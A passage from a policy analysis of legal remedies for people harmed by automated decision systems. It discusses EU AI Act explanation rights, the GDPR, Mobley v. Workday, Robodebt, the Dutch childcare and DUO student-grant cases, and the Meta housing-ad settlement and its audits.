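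Opponents had argued that the directive would add another layer of rules on top of the AI Act and the revised product rules. Their worry about cost is reasonable, but each set of rules protects different things. Without the directive, a person with a purely financial loss must rely on the ordinary law of her own country, and her chances may depend on how willing its courts are to order a company to disclose its documents.

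### Complaints, explanations and human review

The AI Act's rights to complain and to receive an explanation can help someone obtain a remedy. Under Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, authorities must take complaints into account in their market surveillance. A complaint therefore gives the regulator information, but the regulator doesn't have to decide the complainant's case. The Act's drafters thought complainants would not need more, and a recital on the legal reference site Springlex states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems adversely affect. That view is optimistic for many harms that are small or hard to prove.

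An explanation has to cover the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. A good explanation to a benefit claimant would tell her that the model flagged her because her income varied, that nobody checked the flag, and that the city suspended her payments automatically. She could then send payslips and challenge the suspension. A manual from Austria's social ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue.

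It is unclear whether she can demand one yet. The EU has not postponed Article 86, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the amended timetable in *Article 113* postpones until December 2027 the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk. A claimant could argue that the Act already lists systems like the city's, but the city could answer that no listed system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The EU published the postponement in its Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, which left little time to resolve the question.

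For now, European data protection law is the more useful tool. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected has the right to human intervention, to give her side and to contest the result. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the AI Act's right to an explanation is likely to have limited practical effect because it remains overshadowed by the GDPR's.

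The word "alone" leaves a loophole. If a caseworker approves each suspension after a ten-second glance, the city can argue that a human made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to disclose.

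The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for harm, including distress. The EU Court of Justice has held that a breach alone is not enough and that the person must prove damage. Even minor damage qualifies, but few people will hire a lawyer to prove it.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test of these problems is a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used software from Workday, a maker of human resources systems, and received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he is suing Workday as the employers' agent rather than as a prospective employer, on the theory that agents can be liable under federal discrimination law. In July 2024 the court let the claims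 proceed.

The theory matters for remedy because a software company serves thousands of employers. If Mobley could sue only employers, he would need a hundred lawsuits to challenge one product, and each employer could argue that its few rejections prove nothing.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin preliminarily certified a group of applicants aged 40 and over who could join Mobley's age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). An age claim of this kind is a "collective action", which people have to join actively. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes certification as a two-step process. The first step lets the parties notify people and gather evidence. The defendant then usually asks the court to break up the group, which prompts a stricter examination. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at the first step, according to Bloomberg Government's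 *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday objected that millions of people might qualify. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*.

Progress since then has been slow. A week before their January 2026 deadline for seeking a class action, the plaintiffs asked for six more months, saying that Workday had produced documents late or incompletely. In an order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could adequately represent the group without changing their approach or bringing in other lawyers. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a March ruling on part of the complaint changed little. In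 June the judge allowed claims under California law to continue because Workday is based in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. By September the plaintiffs were seeking class status, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes, which would also cover race, sex and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It argues that the disputed features came from two companies, that each employer switches them on and sets them up, and that there is no evidence the software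 scored most of the 15,000.

Two of Workday's arguments concern records. One is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others produced do not include it. The other is that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The second argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications fail at any employer, so applicants' accounts could hardly reveal even a large difference between the two groups. A proper comparison would need the scores, outcomes and ages of everyone who applied.

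If the claim fails for lack of age data, it will be because nobody had to collect them years earlier. New York City's audit law does not require a test for age bias either. An employer may have good reasons not to ask applicants their age, but an auditor could hold that information where recruiters can't see it.

The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The applicants also have less federal support than before. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, backed Mobley early in the case but has since deleted the guidance it cited. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal effects rather than intent. Most applicants are therefore left with private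 lawsuits and state law.

### What appeals and compensation schemes have delivered

Social media offers the largest body of evidence on appeals. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user whose post or account a platform restricts has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. The European Commission has counted about 165 million such complaints since 2024. Platforms reversed roughly 30 per cent of the decisions challenged.

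So many reversals show that an easy appeal offered alongside the original decision can reach people on a scale no court could match. The reversals are a poor measure of how often platforms make mistakes, because users who think they are right are more likely to appeal. Not every decision came from AI, although software makes or prompts a large share of them. The platforms were also reviewing their own decisions. Users can take a dispute to an independent body, and in the first half of 2025 these bodies sided with users in about half of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But they had only about 1,800 disputes to review, and their decisions do not bind the platforms.

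Remedy is more complicated than restoring a post when a government has taken people's money, as Australia's did under the Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme used automated calculations, without machine learning, to claim back welfare payments. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and assumed that she had earned that amount every fortnight. If someone claimed benefits while out of work for half the year and then earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the other half, the calculation gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported none. The government then billed her for the supposed overpayment, and she had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

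In November 2019 the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts, and the refunds began that July. Once the government had admitted the fault, refunding people went fairly quickly, because it already knew who had paid, how much, and which debts were based on averaging, so most people did not need to prove anything.

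Compensation for the harm itself took longer. A class action settlement in 2020 provided A$112 million, including legal costs, for about 400,000 people, or at most A$280 each on average. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then uncovered documents about what officials had known of the scheme's legal problems. The people who settled in 2020 had not been able to see this evidence, which the lawyers then used to reopen the case. In September 2025, about a decade after the first debts, the government agreed, subject to the court's approval, to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the first sum.

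The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was only partly about machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to choose applications for closer checks, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. But staff had pursued families before then, sometimes by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The worst losses came from a harsh reading of the law, under which a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could oblige a family to repay a whole year's benefit, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. A fair model would have changed which families received these demands, but not how much they had to repay.

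In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Nearly 70,000 people applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the authorities have accepted more than 40,000 of them. Parents could receive the flat sum without first proving every loss. Creditors could have taken the money, so the government also had to pause debt collection and pay off many private debts. Parents who lost more than €30,000 needed a fuller assessment, and many waited years beyond the legal deadlines. Courts ordered the authorities to pay penalties for the delays. Some children had also spent years in care, which compensation could not undo.

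The Australian and Dutch schemes differed most in the records available and in what they tried to repay. Australia could calculate refunds from its own files. The Dutch authorities had to find out who had suffered and reconstruct how a debt had led to a lost job or home, often ten years later. A benefits office that keeps good logs can calculate refunds as Australia did, at least for the money it withheld.

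### One claim at a time, or all together

Suppose the wrongful suspensions cost the city's 1,400 honest claimants an average of $150 each in late fees and interest. No lawyer would take a $150 case, but the claims total $210,000, which might justify one lawsuit or a regulator's time. If the city opens a compensation scheme and one claimant in ten applies, it pays $21,000 and can still say that everyone had the chance of a remedy.

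A collective remedy also suits these harms because the model treated all irregular earners alike, so a court needs to decide only once whether that was lawful. Individual appeals help the people who file them, who tend to have more time, confidence and support than those who don't. The city could also settle each appeal quietly and keep the rule that caused it.

People harmed by AI systems often start lawsuits themselves. In the cases counted by *What Comes After Harm?*, affected users brought 84 and affected non-users brought 27, compared with 44 by advocacy groups and 23 by regulators. These figures contradict the paper's statement that regulators and advocacy groups began more lawsuits than those directly affected. The main difficulty for affected people seems to be getting a result, where regulators do much better.

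The case for individual remedy is that people harmed by the same system can suffer very different losses, which an average conceals. One claimant may have lost nothing because her sister lent her the rent, while another lost her flat. A uniform payment of $150 would be too much for the first and insultingly little for the second. Collective settlements can also give up claims that members barely know they have, as the first Robodebt settlement came close to doing, and lawyers may prefer a quick deal to a good one. Some people also want to be heard, and a cheque from a settlement fund doesn't give them that.

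Who receives compensation from a group lawsuit depends partly on how people join it. American class actions for damages usually include everyone affected unless they opt out, whereas the age discrimination claim in Mobley v. Workday covers only people who signed up. Automatic inclusion reaches far more people, especially those who never learned that software had assessed them. In the EU, approved organisations can seek compensation on behalf of consumers, including for breaches of the AI Act. But that procedure covers only claims against businesses, so a person seeking compensation from a city over a benefits decision would probably need to use a different one.

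For harms like those in the benefits case, the best remedy starts collectively and then allows individual claims. The city would use its logs to find all 1,400 people, correct their files and pay each a fixed sum without requiring an application. Anyone who had lost more could ask an independent reviewer for the rest by a set deadline, even after cashing the first payment. If the city's missing records made a loss hard to prove, the reviewer would accept the claimant's reasonable account unless the city could disprove it. This rule would give the city a financial reason to keep its logs.

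## Two cases that ran from discovery to remedy

The Dutch government is repaying about 10,000 current and former students whom it penalised after checks that fell unfairly on students with a migration background. That case has produced public records at nearly every stage, from the first press reports to the payments. An American case about housing advertisements on Facebook ended with a redesigned system, numerical targets and an outside verifier. It fell short of remedy because the settlement contains no payment to anyone who missed an advertisement, though people often cite the case as a success.

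### How DUO chose students to check

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. According to *Procesbelang* (2026), a government document, the student-finance agency DUO both awards the grants and supervises them. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate, often with a home visit.

The score, described by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), involved no machine learning. It ran from 0 to 180 and depended on only three facts. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents, and a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. The reason for the distance rule is obvious, since a student registered a few streets from her parents could easily still be living with them. But students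 with a non-European background (those born outside Europe or with a parent who was) were also more likely to live near their parents and to be in vocational education.

DUO could have noticed this skew during the pilots it ran from 2009 to 2012, before the full launch, but it went unnoticed for more than ten years. According to a later letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, Dutch media reported in late June 2023 that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background and that some inspectors had behaved badly during home visits. DUO has selected students at random since that month.

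### An audit without anyone's ethnicity

DUO gave its data to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, but had no record of students' origins, so it asked the national statistics office for grouped figures. The office rounded each count to the nearest ten and withheld groups of fewer than ten people. The auditors could then see, for example, what share of young vocational students living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, without learning any individual's origin.

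Holstege and colleagues, several of them from Algorithm Audit, later re-audited the score to test a tool for auditors who can't get even grouped figures. The tool starts with all students in one group and keeps splitting whichever group varies most in its risk classifications. It uses 80 per cent of the data to form the groups and the rest to check that the differences between them are not due to chance. For 2014 it found three groups among 214,599 students:

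| Typical members | Students | Classified as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

A rough estimate from these figures is that 28 per cent of students with a non-European background were classified as high risk, compared with 18 per cent of other students. This assumes that origin made no difference within each group.

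The tool was only partly responsible for the discovery. It sorted students by the same three facts that determined the score, so it was almost bound to find groups with very different scores. The evidence of discrimination came from comparing those groups with the statistics office's figures. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination on its own. European law allows a rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, and no clustering method can determine whether a rule meets that test.

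### From an apology to repayment

In March 2024 the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised, but repaying the students required a separate decision. A court in Overijssel ruled in one case that DUO had obtained its evidence of fraud unlawfully and could not use it, as the magazine LINDA. reported in *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. In November 2024 the education minister, Eppo Bruins, set aside €61 million, about €6,000 for each of the roughly 10,000 students, to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had followed a risk-based check since 2012. The government reversed them because the evidence had been obtained unlawfully, so students did not have to prove where they had lived.

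The first repayments went out in September 2025, beginning with the simplest files. *Stand van de Uitvoering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), the education ministry's June progress report, lists complications such as students who are behind on other debts to DUO, have already won part of an appeal, or have moved without leaving a current address. The report omits the number of students repaid and the amount paid, so it doesn't show how far the scheme has got. The ministry expects to finish in 2028.

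Compensation for the harm itself is separate. In April 2026 the ministry accepted that the state was liable, because DUO had broken the ban on discrimination and data protection law, and its home visits had violated students' privacy. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out the offers:

| Group | People | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit but no penalty, 2012–2023 | About 12,000 | €500 |
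| Home visit and a fine or repayment demand, 2012–2023 | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Home visit during the pilots, 2009–2012 | At most 4,000 | The same flat sums, but only for those who come forward |

The records of the pilot group are too poor for DUO to identify everyone in it, so people in that group have to find out about the scheme themselves, up to 17 years after the visit. DUO knows exactly who belongs to the other two groups and will write to them.

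People who accept the flat sum give up further claims. If they choose an individual assessment instead, they permanently lose the flat offer, have to prove their losses and may end up with less. This is harsher than letting people keep a basic payment and claim the rest later. The ministry has reserved €4 million for independent legal help, which should at least make the choice better informed.

DUO will run the scheme itself, although some students doubt that it can judge their claims objectively. The ministry argues that one agency can send the repayment and the compensation offer together. It expects to spend €80 million, about half of it on administration. Even if all 26,000 people took part, administration would cost around €1,500 per person, three times the smaller compensation offer.

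The scheme will also pay some students who did live with their parents. The ministry accepts this because the state's evidence was unlawful in every case. Two weeks after the announcement, Boomsma (2026) proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, which agreed that people wrongly labelled as fraudsters deserve compensation but called part of the plan unjust. The objection has moral force, but excluding the guilty would mean reinvestigating thousands of old addresses, and honest students would wait even longer.

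DUO still wants a new risk model but lacks enough reliable data to validate one, no doubt partly because its old checks concentrated on students whom the discriminatory score had flagged. In the meantime, it has tried asking randomly chosen students for a document such as a rental contract. Most complied, and DUO is making this request a regular step before more intrusive checks such as home visits.

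### The case against Meta

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see the advertisement, and Meta's algorithms then determine which of those people see it. In 2019 Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues separated the two effects by running pairs of advertisements under matched conditions, so that differences in the audience would come from Meta's algorithms. They found that delivery was skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser had chosen neutral settings.

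By then the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already filed a complaint, in August 2018, about both targeting and delivery. It charged Meta with discrimination in March 2019, and Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge. The Justice Department then had 30 days to sue, but the two sides agreed to suspend the deadline and negotiated for three years. The department filed both its lawsuit and the settlement on 21 June 2022.

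In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce the skew in ad delivery and to pay a civil penalty of $115,054. The penalty was trivial for Meta, but ProPublica reported that it was the most the law allowed.

The new system, called the Variance Reduction System, compares two audiences. One is everyone who fits the advertiser's settings and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms, weighted by how many each person saw. The other is the audience that actually saw the housing advertisement. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive only 40 per cent of the views. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

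$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.5-0.4|+|0.5-0.6|\right)=0.10$$

Removing the gap would require Meta to move a tenth of the views from women to men. The system shifts views by raising or lowering the housing advertiser's bid in the automated auction for each space on a user's screen, depending on who the user is. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

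In January 2023 Meta and the department agreed what share of housing advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10 or 5 per cent. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024:

| Variance | Target, 300 views or more | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
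|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, sometimes narrowly. In the Guidehouse report on the last four months of 2023, 81.3 per cent of advertisements with at least 300 views met the looser race limit, against a target of 80.1 per cent.

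Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse tested Meta's method of calculation on artificial data, but for the real advertisements it had only totals that Meta supplied. It could confirm that Meta had calculated its figures correctly from those totals, but had little means of checking whether the totals were accurate.

### Whether Meta's system worked

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test, reported in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, half to measure race and half to measure sex, and spent $20 on each copy. In each pair, they labelled one copy as housing, which switches the system on. Meta may reject real housing advertisements without that label, so they advertised other things, such as golf and a hair product.

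With the system, the variance by race fell from above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs to below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's true baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adjusted advertisements, which may make the system look somewhat better than it is. But the system clearly had an effect, because products with very different usual audiences ended up with similar ones.

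The adjusted advertisements, however, reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost advertisers 12 per cent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. A housing advertiser with a fixed budget could therefore reach a more balanced but smaller audience, and some people in the group the system was meant to help could miss an advertisement they would otherwise have seen.

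The settlement allowed this because its targets count views rather than people. In the researchers' example, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced. The targets also give small and large campaigns equal weight. Using a sample of political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta exempted the largest 19 per cent, as the looser race target would roughly permit, 79 per cent of all views would not be subject to the limit. They did not find that Meta had done this.

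Fairer delivery can cost less than this. When the researchers split the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the advertisements reached more people from nearly every group than they did under Meta's system for the same money.

Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where the company had no legal targets and the system had much less effect. The audience for the hair product advertisement was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system, 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and about 43 per cent when it was labelled as housing. This small test used only one product, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

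Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The agreement does not require Meta to keep the system running after that. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, which cover 20 of the roughly 41 months the system ran under supervision. Without newer figures, outsiders would have to repeat the paired tests to learn whether Meta still corrects the skew.

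### Nothing for those who missed an advertisement

The government had sought damages as well as a penalty, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It settled for the penalty and gave up its own claims for money over the same conduct. The penalty went to the state, and no user received anything under the agreement.

Individual payments would have been hard to arrange. A woman who never saw an advertisement for a flat doesn't know that she missed it, and nobody can say whether she would have applied or got the flat. But the government could have sought a collective remedy, such as having Meta pay for extra housing advertisements to the groups that had seen too few. Instead, advertisers and users bore much of the burden of making delivery fairer.

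### What the two cases share

| Stage | DUO | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Pilots from 2009 to 2012 did not stop the skewed score | The settlement describes none |
| Harm discovery | Press reports, June 2023 | Press reports from 2016, academic tests from 2019 |
| Audit | Algorithm Audit, with national statistics | Academics from outside; Guidehouse from 2023 |
| Publication | Findings sent to parliament in 2024 | Academic papers and Guidehouse's reports |
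| Enforcement | Court ruling on evidence; reversal of all penalties, November 2024 | Charge in 2019, settlement in 2022, supervision until 2026 |
| Remedy | Repayments from September 2025, compensation until 2030 | None in the settlement |

Assessment before release was weak in both cases. In DUO's case, discovery took more than eleven years from the launch of the score, far longer than anything that followed. The first repayment came 27 months after the press reports. In Meta's case, the delay came during enforcement, with almost four and a half years between HUD's complaint and the start of the new system. Dutch taxpayers will pay about €141 million for repayments, compensation and administration. Meta paid its small penalty, Guidehouse's fees and the cost of building the system.

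Both cases depended on evidence that outsiders could obtain. DUO handed over its records, and anyone could test Meta's ad delivery by buying advertisements, just as any user could test Twitter's photo cropping. The investigators also needed data on race or origin, which neither organisation held directly. The Dutch statistics office supplied it in grouped form, and American researchers inferred it from voter records. Without such data, an auditor might find that a system treats neighbourhoods or age groups differently without learning whom this harms.

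A forum with legal power then turned the findings into obligations. The Dutch minister answered to parliament and faced courts that could throw out DUO's evidence. Meta faced a federal charge and later a court order. Each forum could also demand something specific, which was the reversal of about 10,000 penalties in the Dutch case and a set of percentage targets in Meta's. The choice of target mattered because reversing a penalty returns money to a student, whereas Meta could meet its percentages while fewer people saw the advertisements.

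Access to evidence, legal power and a measurable target are plausible conditions for success, but these cases can't prove that they are necessary or sufficient without a comparison with similar cases that failed. The two cases also can't show how often accountability pipelines work, because they were chosen for going unusually far. The low rate of compensation in *What Comes After Harm?* is a better guide to that, despite its faults. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the country's government agencies, and most of those algorithms have been neither investigated by a newspaper nor audited.
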